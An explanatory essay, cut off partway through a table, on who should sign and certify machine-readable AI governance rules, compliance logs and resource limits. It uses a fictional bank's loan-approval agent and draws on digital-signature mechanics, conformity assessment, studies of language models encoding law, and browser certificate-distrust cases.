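# Who should certify machine-readable AI governance rules: standards bodies, regulators, licensed certifiers or the companies themselves

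## Rules, records and limits, and what a signature on them proves

Machine-readable AI governance rules are requirements on AI systems, written in a structured format that software can check or enforce. A company that runs an AI system under such rules also produces compliance records, which are logs, test results or declarations that it offers as evidence of having followed them. It may also set resource limits, which cap the money, computing power, time or number of actions the system may use. Rules, records and limits are all files, and anyone who relies on one needs to know who vouches for it. They usually find out from a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows which key approved the file and whether the file has changed since. The signer vouches for the file by signing it, and the verifier is the party or program that checks the signature before relying on the file. Standards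 bodies, regulators, private certifiers and the companies themselves could all be signers, and governments and industry have not settled which of them should sign what.

This example uses an imaginary European bank and illustrative figures. The bank builds and uses its own AI agent, which reads consumer loan applications and approves or refuses them. This makes the bank both developer ("provider" in EU law) and deployer. Its rule is that a person reviews every refusal. Its record is a daily log of the agent's decisions and who reviewed them. Its limit is that each day the agent may approve at most 200,000 euros in loans and use at most 5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Formats for writing down such rules, records and limits already exist. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that travels with an agent and lists what it may and may not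 do, its obligations and the evidence it must produce.

### How a digital signature works

The bank first generates a pair of linked keys, which are essentially very large numbers. It signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the public key so that anyone can check the signatures. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued for federal agencies in 2023, approves three methods. RSA is the oldest and the easiest to understand.

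When the bank signs Tuesday's log with RSA, its software first runs the log through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length number called the digest. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest. The software then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. To check the signature, a verifier computes the digest again from the log it received, applies the public key to the signature, and compares the two results.

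In an example with small numbers, the bank picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, n = 33, and a public exponent, e = 3. It keeps a private exponent, d = 7, secret. If the digest of Tuesday's log is m = 4, the signature is s = m^d mod n, the remainder when 4^7 (16,384) is divided by 33, which is 16. The verifier computes s^e mod n by dividing 16^3 (4,096) by 33, and the remainder is 4, which matches the digest. If a clerk has since deleted a line, the log gives a different digest, say 5, and the match fails. Anyone can factor 33 and work out the private exponent, so NIST requires a product of at least 2,048 bits, which is more than 600 decimal digits. Real systems also pad the digest before signing it.

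A large quantum computer could defeat all three methods. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, the US Secretary of Commerce approved two federal standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024. This matters for a loan log that a court may want to open in fifteen years.

A valid signature shows which key signed a file, but not who owns that key. Anybody can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim, in NIST's example, to be the President of the United States. A verifier therefore needs someone it trusts to link the key to its owner. Usually a certification authority does this by signing a certificate, a small file stating that a public key belongs to, for example, a particular bank. (Auditors also issue "certificates", but those concern whether a product meets requirements, not who owns a key.) The verifier must also decide which signers to accept, typically by consulting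 a trust list.

Anything more that a signature proves depends on the private key staying private. A thief who copies the bank's key can sign false logs that pass every check, and so can a supplier that generated the keys for the bank and kept a copy. NIST's definition of a signatory covers devices and processes as well as people and organisations, so the bank may let a server sign the log at midnight with nobody looking at it, and the signature will still be valid.

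### What a valid signature leaves open

The organisations that design signed formats acknowledge how little a signature proves. W3C, the consortium that writes standards for the web, has developed a format for signed statements called verifiable credentials. By May 2025, all but two of the documents that define it had become web standards, according to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025). W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims" in a credential. C2PA (2025), a coalition whose signed labels record where a photograph or video came from, likewise says that checking a label shows whether the record is well-formed and free of tampering, but not whether it is true.

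Suppose the bank's log for Tuesday lists 140 refusals, each with the name of the employee who reviewed it. The signature verifies even if the employee clicked "confirm" on all 140 in ten minutes, about four seconds each. It also verifies if the agent's software crashed at noon and lost twelve refusals before they reached the log, because it covers only the file as it stood at signing. The same is true if the bank wrote the log on Friday and dated it Tuesday; NIST leaves the timing of signed messages to separate guidance. The signature also doesn't show whether human review of refusals satisfies the law, or whether 200,000 euros is a sensible ceiling for a bank of that size.

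NIST cautions that nobody can infer from a failed signature check whether the data is correct. For example, if an email system changes the line breaks in an accurate log, the signature check will fail.

By signing, however, the bank gives up the ability to deny later that it issued the log. NIST calls this non-repudiation, meaning that a third party can confirm that the file came from the holder of the key. If the log turns out to be false, the supervisor knows whom to ask. A signature ties a statement to a party, and how far the statement can be trusted depends on what that party knows and what it stands to lose if the statement is wrong. The choice of signer therefore matters more than the choice of algorithm.

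### The rule, the record and the limit

To vouch for a rule, a signer has to understand the requirement behind it and judge whether the machine-readable version, the encoding, means the same thing. Writing "A person reviews every refusal" as a condition that software can test raises several questions. If a customer asks for 8,000 euros and the agent offers 3,000, has it refused? Does an application that lapses because a document is missing count as a refusal? Is the review complete when an employee opens the case, or only if the employee has the power to reverse the decision? Answering these questions takes a lawyer's reading of the source and an engineer's reading of the code, but no knowledge of what happened at the bank on a particular day.

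To vouch for the log, the signer must have watched the agent's decisions, or have tested the system that writes the log and compared a sample of entries with the customer files. Because there is a new log every day, an outside signer would have to connect to the bank's systems or examine them at intervals. If it examines them at intervals, it is vouching for the way the bank keeps its logs and only indirectly for any particular day's log.

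A limit requires a judgement about the future. Whoever vouches for the ceiling of 200,000 euros a day needs to know how much the bank can afford to lose before its staff notice a fault. If noticing takes three days, the ceiling caps bad lending at 600,000 euros, provided the counter catches every loan. Two copies of the agent with separate counters could lend twice as much. The ceiling of 5 million tokens a day limits the number of applications instead, to about 250 if each uses about 20,000 tokens. Neither ceiling does much for customers whom the agent wrongly turns down, because an agent that refuses everybody lends nothing and never approaches the euro limit.

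The limit can also change what the rule covers. Once the agent has approved 200,000 euros, it might refuse the next sound application, in which case a person must review it. If the agent instead holds the application until morning, there is no refusal and so no review. A signer who approves the limit without reading the rule may miss this.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish jointly for such work, makes the same distinction. It uses "verification" for confirming that a claim is truthful, typically a claim about past events, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. In this sense, checking the bank's log is verification and checking its limit is validation. Both go well beyond verifying a signature, which is only arithmetic.

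### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC classifies it by who carries it out. In first-party assessment, the organisation examines itself or what it supplies, or hires a consultant it controls to do so. In second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the result, as a purchaser does. ISO/IEC's examples of second parties include regulators that apply consumer-protection law. Third-party assessors are independent of the provider and have no user interest. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, meaning freedom from another party's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, and an assessor may have one without the other.

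| Activity | What it consists of | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | A recognised body agrees on requirements and publishes them for common use | A committee publishes a standard on human review of automated decisions |
| Declaration | A first party states that it meets the requirements | The bank signs its own log |
| Certification | A third party attests that a product, process, person or organisation meets the requirements | An audit firm tests the agent and signs a certificate |
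| Accreditation | A recognised body attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent | A national accreditation body examines the audit firm |
| Licensing | A government permits a private body to certify others | A ministry authorises the audit firm to certify lending agents |

Strictly speaking, "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms. The Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* lists certification as not applicable to a first party, which may only make a declaration. Still, people commonly use the word for a declaration of compliance by the party that the rule binds. ISO/IEC also has no term for an attestation by a second party, which leaves a gap on the regulator's side.

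Accreditation and licensing are separate, and a certifier can hold either one without the other. Accreditation is a finding about competence, made by a body whose authority may come from government, contracts or market acceptance. A licence is a permission that only a public authority can grant or remove. Standards are usually voluntary, though the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning signal from noise* (2023) notes that a law can make them binding.

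The value of any of these attestations depends on the assessor and the requirements it applied. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, give the example of a coffee pot, which cannot be shown to be safe by a standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. Similarly, a certificate for the bank's token counter would be accurate but irrelevant to bad loans. The value also depends on what the certifier examined. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of an international expert group, notes that people often mistake certification of a management system, meaning the way an organisation runs its processes, for certification of a product. The bank could hold a certificate for its management of AI even if nobody outside the bank had ever tested the lending agent.

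As ISO/IEC points out, an attestation is not by itself a legal guarantee. The body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it, but the digital signature stays mathematically valid, so a verifier that checks only the signature will still accept a withdrawn certificate.

### Four candidate signers

Agarwal and Nene's *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025) assigns laws to governments, standards and assessment procedures to standards organisations, and certification to developers and auditors together, which puts the assessed party and its assessor in the same layer. The expert group convened by the Schwartz Reisman Institute argues instead that governments should set the objectives, because only they have democratic backing to do so, and could then license or approve private certifiers to check compliance. Neither scheme assigns a signer to each file, and there are arguments for each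 of the four candidates.

Standards bodies bring together the experts who negotiated the wording of a requirement, so they are well placed to judge whether a machine-readable version keeps its meaning. Regulators have legal authority over the requirement and answer to the public for how they use it. Licensed private certifiers can develop the staff and testing skills to examine many systems, and the government can revoke the licence of any that do the work badly. Developers and deployers see what their systems do every day and can sign a log as fast as the agent fills it.

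## Turning legal text into a rule a machine can check

Whoever signs a rule, someone must turn a law or policy into a file that a machine can check. The work has six steps: choosing the source text, settling what it means, encoding it, testing the encoding, signing it, and updating it when the law changes. At most of these steps, the people with the authority to decide lack the skill to do the work.

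### Choosing the text and settling its meaning

Legislatures, and the ministries and regulators they delegate to, have authority over the legal text. Finding all the relevant text takes a lawyer, because the provisions that decide a case may be spread across several documents. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied the test for whether a Korean company is a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), a status that brings tax, finance and procurement benefits. Applying the test to one company in March 2017 requires at least five provisions, from a statute, a decree, the decree's annexes and the addenda to past amendments. Anyone who encoded only the main text would have missed a 2014 addendum that let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep the status until 31 March 2018, even if they had exceeded the new ceilings.

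The nearest source for the bank's rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It restricts decisions made solely by automated means and, where it allows them under a contract or with consent, gives the person affected a right to human intervention. It does not require a person to review every refusal. The bank adopted that requirement as a cautious reading of the article, and another bank might review only the refusals that customers contest.

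Courts make the final decision on what a legal text means, but only when a case reaches them. Until then, officials may publish an interpretation. Bae reports that the Korean administration generally follows those of the Ministry of Government Legislation, although they do not bind the courts. Some questions have no official answer. In 2018, Korean law let a company that outgrew the SME ceilings keep its SME status for a three-year grace period. The second paragraph of the 2014 addendum denied this grace period to the companies the addendum protected, but it can be read as denying it only while the protection lasted or permanently. On the first reading, a company still above the ceilings in April 2018 remained an SME for another three years, and on the second it lost the status at once. Bae found no court decision or ministry interpretation on the point. A program that decides SME status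 must still give an answer, so whoever writes it has to pick a reading.

### Encoding the bank's rule as a Policy Card

Mavračić proposes Policy Cards, a format for rules that travel with an agent. Each file has ten required sections, and the right-hand column shows how the bank might fill them in.

| Section | Contents | In the bank's card |
|---|---|---|
| meta | Name, version, owner, dates | Version 1.0.0, owner "Credit Compliance" |
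| scope | Application, stakeholders, jurisdictions | Consumer loan decisions |
| applicable_policies | Laws and internal policies behind the card | Article 22, the bank's lending policy |
| controls | Rules on the agent's actions, and time-limited exceptions | The refusal rules below |
| obligations | Actions that must follow under stated conditions | Tell applicants how to contest a refusal |
| monitoring | What to log, how long to keep it, how often to review it | Reviewer and time of review, kept for a year |
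| kpis_thresholds | Performance targets and automatic failures | Failure: a refusal sent without review |
| change_management | Approval and rollback of new versions | Two approvals per version |
| assurance_mapping | Codes for clauses of outside frameworks | Codes for NIST's AI risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act |
| references | Related documents | Data-protection impact assessment |

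Each rule under "controls" names a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect. There are three possible effects: allow, deny, or require escalation, which holds the action until a person decides. Mavračić's example for a payments agent allows small low-risk payments, denies any payment where the customer's identity check has failed, and escalates any payment with a risk score of 0.70 or more. The bank's rule could look like this, with the agent as the subject and the loan application as the resource:

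| Rule | Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-REFUSE | refuse_application | true | require_escalation |
| AR-REDUCE | approve_loan | amount_offered < amount_requested | require_escalation |
| AR-APPROVE | approve_loan | amount_offered == amount_requested | allow |

The first row looks like a complete translation of "a person reviews every refusal", but the card has a second row because the bank's lawyers decided that offering 3,000 euros to someone who asked for 8,000 is a partial refusal. If they had decided otherwise, the card would still look complete without that row. If the agent's software closes incomplete applications through a separate action called close_application, none of the three rules covers those cases and nobody reviews them.

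The bank could instead put the review under "obligations". The refusal letter would then go out at once and a person would review the case later, which is a different rule for the customer. The choice also affects which software can enforce the card. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, point out that Rego and Cedar, two policy languages used in industry, have no built-in way to express an obligation. An engineer has to write a separate rule that checks whether the required action took place. Mavračić lists translating cards into such languages as future work.

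Mavračić gives compliance and governance specialists authority over the card's content, so engineers only have to make the system conform to it. But the specialists must then write conditions like the ones above and know exactly what the software counts as a refusal.

A program called a validator checks that each finished card has all ten sections and no undefined fields, and that its identifiers and dates follow set patterns. The card must list at least one automatic failure and at least one code for each outside framework. It must not expire before it takes effect, and its retention period for records must be at least as long as the interval between reviews. Any evidence a rule requires must appear among the logged fields, and every effect must be one of the three permitted words.

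None of these checks tests legal meaning. If someone changes the effect of AR-REFUSE to "allow", every refusal goes out unreviewed and the card still passes. It also passes if the condition contains a typo, because the published schema accepts any text as a condition. The bank can enter a code for a clause of the AI Act without complying with it.

The checks also don't detect gaps between rules. Mavračić prints three of the rules from the payments agent's card, which passes the validator. The first allows payments only to known payees, the second escalates payments of 1,000 or more to new payees, and the third denies payments that fail identity, sanctions or similar checks. None of them covers a low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee. Another rule on the card may cover it, but the validator would not detect the gap if none did.

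A card's owner is a free-text field, and nothing links the name in it to a cryptographic key. Before launch, the organisation stores the card's version number and digest in a registry, and compliance officers or auditors can formally approve the card. Checking the file against the digest reveals later changes, but not who is responsible for the file. Mavračić leaves encrypted cards and cryptographic proofs of compliance to later work. The schema rejects any top-level section beyond its ten, so for now a signature would have to go in a separate file.

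### Encodings that run and are wrong

Encoding legal text by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal reports that an experienced coder encodes four or five pages a day. Many researchers therefore now give the job to language models, but the resulting code can run without error and still encode the wrong rule.

In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four English statements into a formal logic in which each norm pairs conditions with consequences. The model had already helped write the framework in the same session. Wiles ran each translation, judged the result and asked for corrections where it looked wrong.

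The first statement was that anyone who is blond or not wearing a tie ought to leave the room. The generated code required everyone to leave. Three of the four test cases were people who should leave, so the results looked correct, and Wiles overlooked the fourth, a woman with a tie who was not blond and should not have had to leave. The model coded the second statement, that every man is obliged to run, correctly, but it wrote who counts as a man into the rule itself. Changing that definition would mean editing every rule that uses it.

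Under the third, if a manager is obliged to do something, his secretary must write it in his agenda. After three rounds the code looked right, but it never checked whether the person was a manager. In one test, the model commented that there should be no obligation because Dave was not a manager, but the code imposed one on his secretary. The fourth required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The model wrote code that fetched live orbital data but measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would calculate a distance of zero between two spacecraft 400 kilometres apart if one were directly above the other.

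Wiles accepted all four translations at the time and found the three errors only while preparing the paper, by comparing each output with what the statement required. The study covers four statements, one old model, one session and one judge, who was also the author, so it cannot give an error rate, and Wiles does not claim one. It does show how a wrong rule can go unnoticed. When the model called a function that did not exist, the code failed to run and the mistake was obvious, but neither the model's checks nor a motivated reader caught the three wrong translations at first.

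*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) used 95 decision models that the Dutch government runs on its planning portal, where people check whether they need a permit. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since superseded, wrote its own versions from the legal text, and Graus could run 58 of them on 13,080 combinations of inputs. Even with the correct inputs and outputs in the prompt, these versions gave the official answer in only 51 to 53% of cases on average. The test is harsh because it gives improbable combinations the same weight as common ones. Structural similarity to the official model was a poor guide to accuracy. One model for wind-turbine noise had a structure close to the official one but matched its answers in only 30% of cases, while a model for alarm installations had two decision steps instead of nine and matched every time.

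Newer models do much better at reproducing a given reading of the law. In November 2026, Bae had four models write programs for the Korean SME test. With the relevant provisions in the prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash's programs agreed with Bae's hand-written encoding on 98.9% of 10,901 company-years. They agreed with the status companies had stated in their annual reports on only 89.0%, and Bae's encoding did so on 89.1%. Much of that gap probably comes from missing facts, such as data on company ownership, and the companies may have misjudged their own status. Still, when the same person writes the encoding and the test, a program can get a nearly perfect score by repeating that person's mistakes.

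An engineer can run the tests, but a lawyer has to supply the right answers, ideally a lawyer who did not write the encoding. The French tax administration has its own tests, written by lawyers. Mlang, a separate implementation of French tax rules, passed all 476 usable cases for 2018, according to Bae's survey. A regulator could publish such tests and vouch for them without vouching for anyone's code.

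*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes a way to choose which cases to check. The method compares several encodings of one provision and uses a solver to list the cases on which they disagree. In a test on nine model-written encodings of ten EU provisions, some of the disagreements matched controversies among legal commentators. A bank could use the method before signing and send its lawyers only the disputed cases, but it would not catch an error that all the encodings share.

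### Signing and updating

For now, whoever deploys the system has the authority in practice to sign its rules. The cryptography is relatively easy, but the tools that connect a signature to enforcement are unfinished. The prototype built by Joshi and colleagues records a digest of the loaded rules with every decision, so an investigator can tell which version applied. A policy can also name the issuers whose credentials it accepts, so that, for example, only a waiver from a particular compliance authority lifts a ban on exporting data. So far, however, the prototype matches issuers' names without checking their signatures.

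When the law changes, the signature on the old encoding stays valid, so somebody must notice the change, work out which cases it affects, and withdraw the old version. A lawyer also has to read the dates set by the legislature correctly. Replacing only the numbers may achieve little. When Bae applied Korea's 2025 revenue ceilings to the years 2015 to 2023, only 3.5% of decisions on company size changed. An addendum to the decree mattered more. Adding it, together with a limit of one grace period per company, raised agreement with the companies' own statements for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. The addendum expired years ago but is still printed at the end of the current decree, so software that reads the current text could easily apply it to new cases.

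Using the newest document can also cause errors, because the US tax authorities publish next year's amounts in the autumn. In Bae's comparison, using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns.

Suppose a new law on automated lending applies only to applications received from 1 January. For some weeks the bank's agent will be deciding December applications under the old rule and January ones under the new. A Policy Card's start and end dates apply to the whole card, so they cannot separate the two groups. The bank would have to write the date of receipt into the conditions, and the signer would have to know to look for it.

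### Whether an official encoding should bind

Governments have begun to publish or run executable versions of their own laws, an approach known as "rules as code". Its supporters disagree about what legal force these versions should have.

The case for making the code binding is that there would then be only one text. Wiles illustrates this with an imaginary robot guard dog whose sales contract is also its operating code, so no developer has to interpret the contract and approximate it in software. But a mistake in the code would also become law. If the third translation were a statute, Dave's secretary would be legally required to make the entry in the agenda, with no English sentence to show that this was an error. Wiles accepts that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are vague on purpose, and would encode only the law that can be formalised and ought to be executable.

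An encoding that only guides would work like the Korean ministry's interpretations, which officials follow but courts may reject. A company could rely on it when dealing with the administration, but would lose that protection if a court read the law differently. An encoding that only informs, like an online calculator, has no legal force, though this distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Graus describes the Dutch decision models as carrying legal authority, and a householder who learns from a government portal that they don't need a permit will usually start building, whatever the portal's formal status.

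*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the provision keeps its ordinary wording and the coded clause has only the authority that the legislation gives it. The legislature could then make an encoded fee table binding but treat an encoding of "adequate human review" as guidance. This seems the most workable answer because some provisions translate into code much better than others. A verifier could not tell from a ministry's signature how much legal weight an encoding has, so the file would need to name the provision that gives the encoding force.

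### Whether signing an encoding is legal interpretation

Some legal scholars hold that encoding a provision means interpreting it. If so, whoever signs an encoding as faithful to the law endorses an interpretation. The Korean addendum supports their view. Bae, who is not a lawyer, chose the reading that permanently denies the grace period, and the other reading gave different results for 78 listed companies. If a ministry had signed that program, those companies would have had an official answer to a question no court had decided, perhaps without anyone at the ministry noticing the question.

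Testing the readings did not remove the need to choose between them. In the 189 company-years where they differ, the companies' statements fit Bae's reading better in 130, and one practising lawyer agreed with it. But the split had been close until an audit corrected errors in the data, and Bae does not treat the companies' practice as settling what the provision means.

The argument is weaker for provisions that leave little room for interpretation. Someone who copies a table of revenue ceilings into a file makes few legal choices beyond the date from which it applies. Provisions at the other extreme require judgement in each case. German health insurers, for example, decide whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital's forecast of how many operations it will perform. An encoder can only write a rule that sends such a case to a person, as "require escalation" does.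 The signer then vouches that a person makes the decision, but not for the quality of that decision.

A signer can also make a narrower claim. The bank's lawyers could write down their reading, including that a reduced offer counts as a refusal, and sign that document. An engineer could then sign a statement that the card implements it. Tests can check the engineer's claim, which involves much less legal judgement. The lawyers' claim is still an interpretation, but a supervisor can see and dispute it.

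Having to interpret the law is not enough reason to bar anyone from signing an encoding. Every company has to interpret the rules it must follow, and the bank's interpretation binds only the bank. The objection is stronger when other people must accept the result. If a certifier signs one encoding for fifty banks, all fifty adopt the same interpretation, and if the regulator signs it, customers and smaller lenders may mistake that interpretation for the law itself.

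## How a verifier decides whose signature to accept

A signature on the bank's rule, log or limit is useful only to those who accept it, whoever signs. Suppose the bank's supervisor receives Tuesday's log with a certificate identifying the signing key as the bank's. The supervisor's software must determine whether to accept that certificate. Web browsers make the same decision whenever they open a secure page, so website certificates are the best precedent for how such decisions are made and who controls them.

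### Checking a certificate

The supervisor's software would make six checks:

1. It checks the signature on the log with the public key in the certificate, as in the RSA example.
2. It reads who issued the certificate and checks that issuer's signature with the issuer's own public key. The issuer is usually an intermediate authority, whose key a higher authority has certified in turn. The software repeats the check up the chain until it reaches the root, the certificate at the top.
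3. It looks for the root on its trust list. A root authority signs its own certificate, so that signature says nothing about whether the authority deserves trust.
4. It confirms that the certificate names the bank, permits this use of the key and is within its dates.
5. It checks whether an issuer has revoked any certificate in the chain.
6. It may also require proof that the issuer entered the certificate in a public log.

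The signature checks are arithmetic, but the contents of the trust list are a decision that somebody made beforehand.

Expiry causes trouble for records kept for a long time. If a court opens Tuesday's log in fifteen years, the bank's certificate will have expired, so the court will need independent evidence of when the bank signed, such as a dated signature from a timestamping service. Software may no longer trust the root either. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, Firefox stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old.

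Revocation works only if the issuer knows that something is wrong and the verifier finds out. In August 2011, attackers were using a forged Google certificate from DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer. According to DShield's *DigiNotar audit*, DigiNotar's status service received queries about the certificate from 300,000 internet addresses, but DigiNotar did not revoke it until 29 August. The reason for a revocation also matters. Mozilla (2026) has proposed separating revocations for stolen keys and wrongly issued certificates from administrative ones, such as a company closing down. The bank's old logs remain credible if it revokes the key because it closed its lending arm, but if a thief copied the key, even logs dated before the theft are in doubt.

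Public logs help website owners find certificates wrongly issued in their names. Browsers now reject certificates without proof of publication, so a forger cannot use a secretly signed certificate against browser users, according to Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují*.

A failure in October 2026 showed that a forged certificate could have passed several of these checks. eMudhra, an Indian issuer, had created eight intermediate certificates in April 2025 with a faulty key generator. The private keys should have been numbers of more than a hundred digits, but all eight were below 256 and one was 4, according to Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm*. Whoever found the flaw proved it by signing the same message with all eight keys. An attacker could have forged a certificate for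 almost any website, and its signatures, chain and dates would all have looked correct.

Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates within hours, using block lists that their makers send out. Apple followed two days later and Microsoft a day after that. Singh, in *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised*, reports that no website certificates from the affected intermediates had appeared in the public logs before Chrome acted. Software that keeps its own copy of the trust list took longer to protect. Go developers, for example, had to rebuild their programs with a corrected version. If governments or platforms ever publish a list of approved AI certifiers, software that keeps its own copy will probably be the last to stop trusting a disgraced certifier.

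### Who controls the list

Three groups share the work of certifying websites. Commercial issuers check who controls a site and sell the certificates. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers meet, agrees on minimum rules for issuing them. The makers of browsers and operating systems, chiefly Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, each keep a trust list. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* describes Chrome's list as containing issuers that "have demonstrated why continued trust in them is justified", and Google itself judges whether an issuer has done so.

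DigiCert, a large issuer, says that browser makers, "especially Google Chrome", decide which issuers to trust, and that the forum does not. An issuer loses nothing for breaking the forum's rules until a list keeper acts, and following them doesn't guarantee that it will stay on the list. List keepers can also set technical terms themselves. Google says in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that it intends to stop trusting issuers' keys of one widely used type, ECDSA P-256, from 15 March 2027. Websites that depend on those keys will have to get new certificates.

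This power has limits. A company can add an issuer to the trust list on its own computers, which overrides Chrome's decision there. Google's list doesn't apply to Chrome on iPhones, because Apple's policies prevent it. But few people change a default list, and most websites cannot risk having Chrome show their visitors a warning page.

The same would probably happen with AI compliance certificates. Suppose a ministry licenses thirty certifiers, but the cloud platform that hosts most lending agents accepts certificates from only four. The other twenty-six would keep their licences but lose most of their customers. The ministry could avoid this by keeping the list itself or requiring platforms to use it, which is roughly what the EU has tried to do with browsers.

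### How DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust lost browsers' trust

The attackers who broke into DigiNotar created their first forged certificate on 10 July 2011. Investigators eventually found 531. According to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*, the forged Google certificate let the attackers pose as Google to users at 298,140 internet addresses, and more than 99% of the addresses that checked the certificate traced back to Iran.

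Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* explains why Mozilla removed DigiNotar completely from its list of trusted certificate issuers. DigiNotar had found and revoked some of the forged certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, although some were for Mozilla's own website. The attackers had also issued certificates without proper logging, so nobody could draw up a complete list to block. Earlier in 2011 another issuer, Comodo, had reported its own wrongly issued certificates at once, and Mozilla blocked only those. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

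A commenter on Mozilla's decision objected that one organisation had acted as judge, jury and executioner, and had punished innocent customers along with the company. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place on the list and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. That answer is reasonable for one browser but weaker when all the large ones act together, because the issuer then has almost no market left.

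Symantec, which ran several issuing businesses including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, was too large for Chrome to stop trusting in a week. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had let outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. After a public debate on a mailing list, Google set out a timetable of more than a year. According to Google's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome first stopped trusting certificates that the old infrastructure issued after 1 December 2017, then those from before June 2016, which were the most at risk. Google planned to reject nearly all the rest by October 2018. Symantec chose to sell the business to DigiCert rather than build a new infrastructure.

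Entrust lost Chrome's trust without any break-in. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blames a misreading of the forum's requirements and says that trying to fix the problem led to further errors unrelated to security. Chrome continued to accept Entrust certificates issued up to 11 November 2024 until they expired, and rejected later ones. Chrome determines the date of issue from a public log's timestamp, which an issuer cannot backdate on its own. The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025) reports that Entrust later sold its certificate business. In 2025 Google used the same method to phase out Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

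A list keeper that drops an AI certifier would face the same choice about certificates already in use. It made sense to honour Entrust's old certificates until they expired, because they still identified the right websites. If an AI certifier has skipped tests, its old certificates are as doubtful as its new ones. But cancelling them all at once might force fifty banks to switch off their lending agents on the same day. A timetable like Symantec's, which stops new certificates first and then cancels the riskiest old ones, would be better in most such cases.

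### The EU rule on state-approved issuers

In 2024 the EU revised eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identity and trust services. The revised law requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which come from issuers that national authorities have approved, and to show users the identity they contain. A browser maker may take precautionary measures against specific certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach, but it must then report them to the authorities. If the issuer keeps its status after an investigation, the authorities ask the browser maker to lift the measures.

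Supporters of the rule argue that elected legislators should not leave this decision to a few companies, most of them American. A public authority must investigate and give reasons, which answers the complaint about judge, jury and executioner. Qualified issuers also check the legal identity of a site's owner, while many ordinary certificates show only that someone controls the domain. In 2011, a commenter on Mozilla's DigiNotar post objected that browsers rejected national issuers that asked applicants for identity cards in person, but accepted others that sent an email.

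Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers campaigned against the draft in 2023. They argued that a single government could approve an issuer that every browser in the EU would have to accept, and use that issuer to intercept traffic. They also expected issuers to improve less if browsers could not easily remove them. Legislators responded by adding a recital to the regulation's explanatory preamble, which says that browser makers remain free to secure domains and encryption as they think best. Critics replied that a recital carries less weight than an article.

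Past cases partly support the critics. In 2011 the Dutch government said that the certificates DigiNotar issued for public services were safe, and Mozilla exempted them. Within days the government audited the company and withdrew its assurance. Mozilla (2013) reported that an issuer under ANSSI, a French government agency on Mozilla's list, had wrongly issued a certificate and installed it on a device that monitored network traffic. eMudhra holds a licence under Indian law. But the browser makers had also accepted DigiNotar and ANSSI, and for about eighteen months eMudhra's guessable keys were under a root on all four major lists.

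The rule would make the most difference in a case like Entrust's. A browser maker could still block certificates like eMudhra's within hours, since anyone could demonstrate the breach, but it would find it harder to remove a qualified issuer for six years of carelessness without a break-in. One way to reduce the conflict is for the browser to rely on the state to identify a site's owner but use its own list of trusted issuers for the connection. An AI verifier could likewise rely on a ministry for a certifier's legal status and keep the right to suspend a compromised key.

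### AIGA, a proposal for certifying AI agents

*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) applies many of these mechanisms to AI agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It isn't a standard, and this version was due to expire on 30 July 2026.

Under the draft, regional authorities test agents and issue certificates that chain up to a single root. Each agent runs on a "kernel", protected software that the agent cannot modify. The kernel intercepts critical operations, keeps the log and contains the off switch. The authority assigns each agent to one of five risk tiers. The draft offers this profile as an adjustable example.

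| Tier | Examples | Approval of critical actions | Check-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Chatbots, filters | None, audit only | Every 24 hours |
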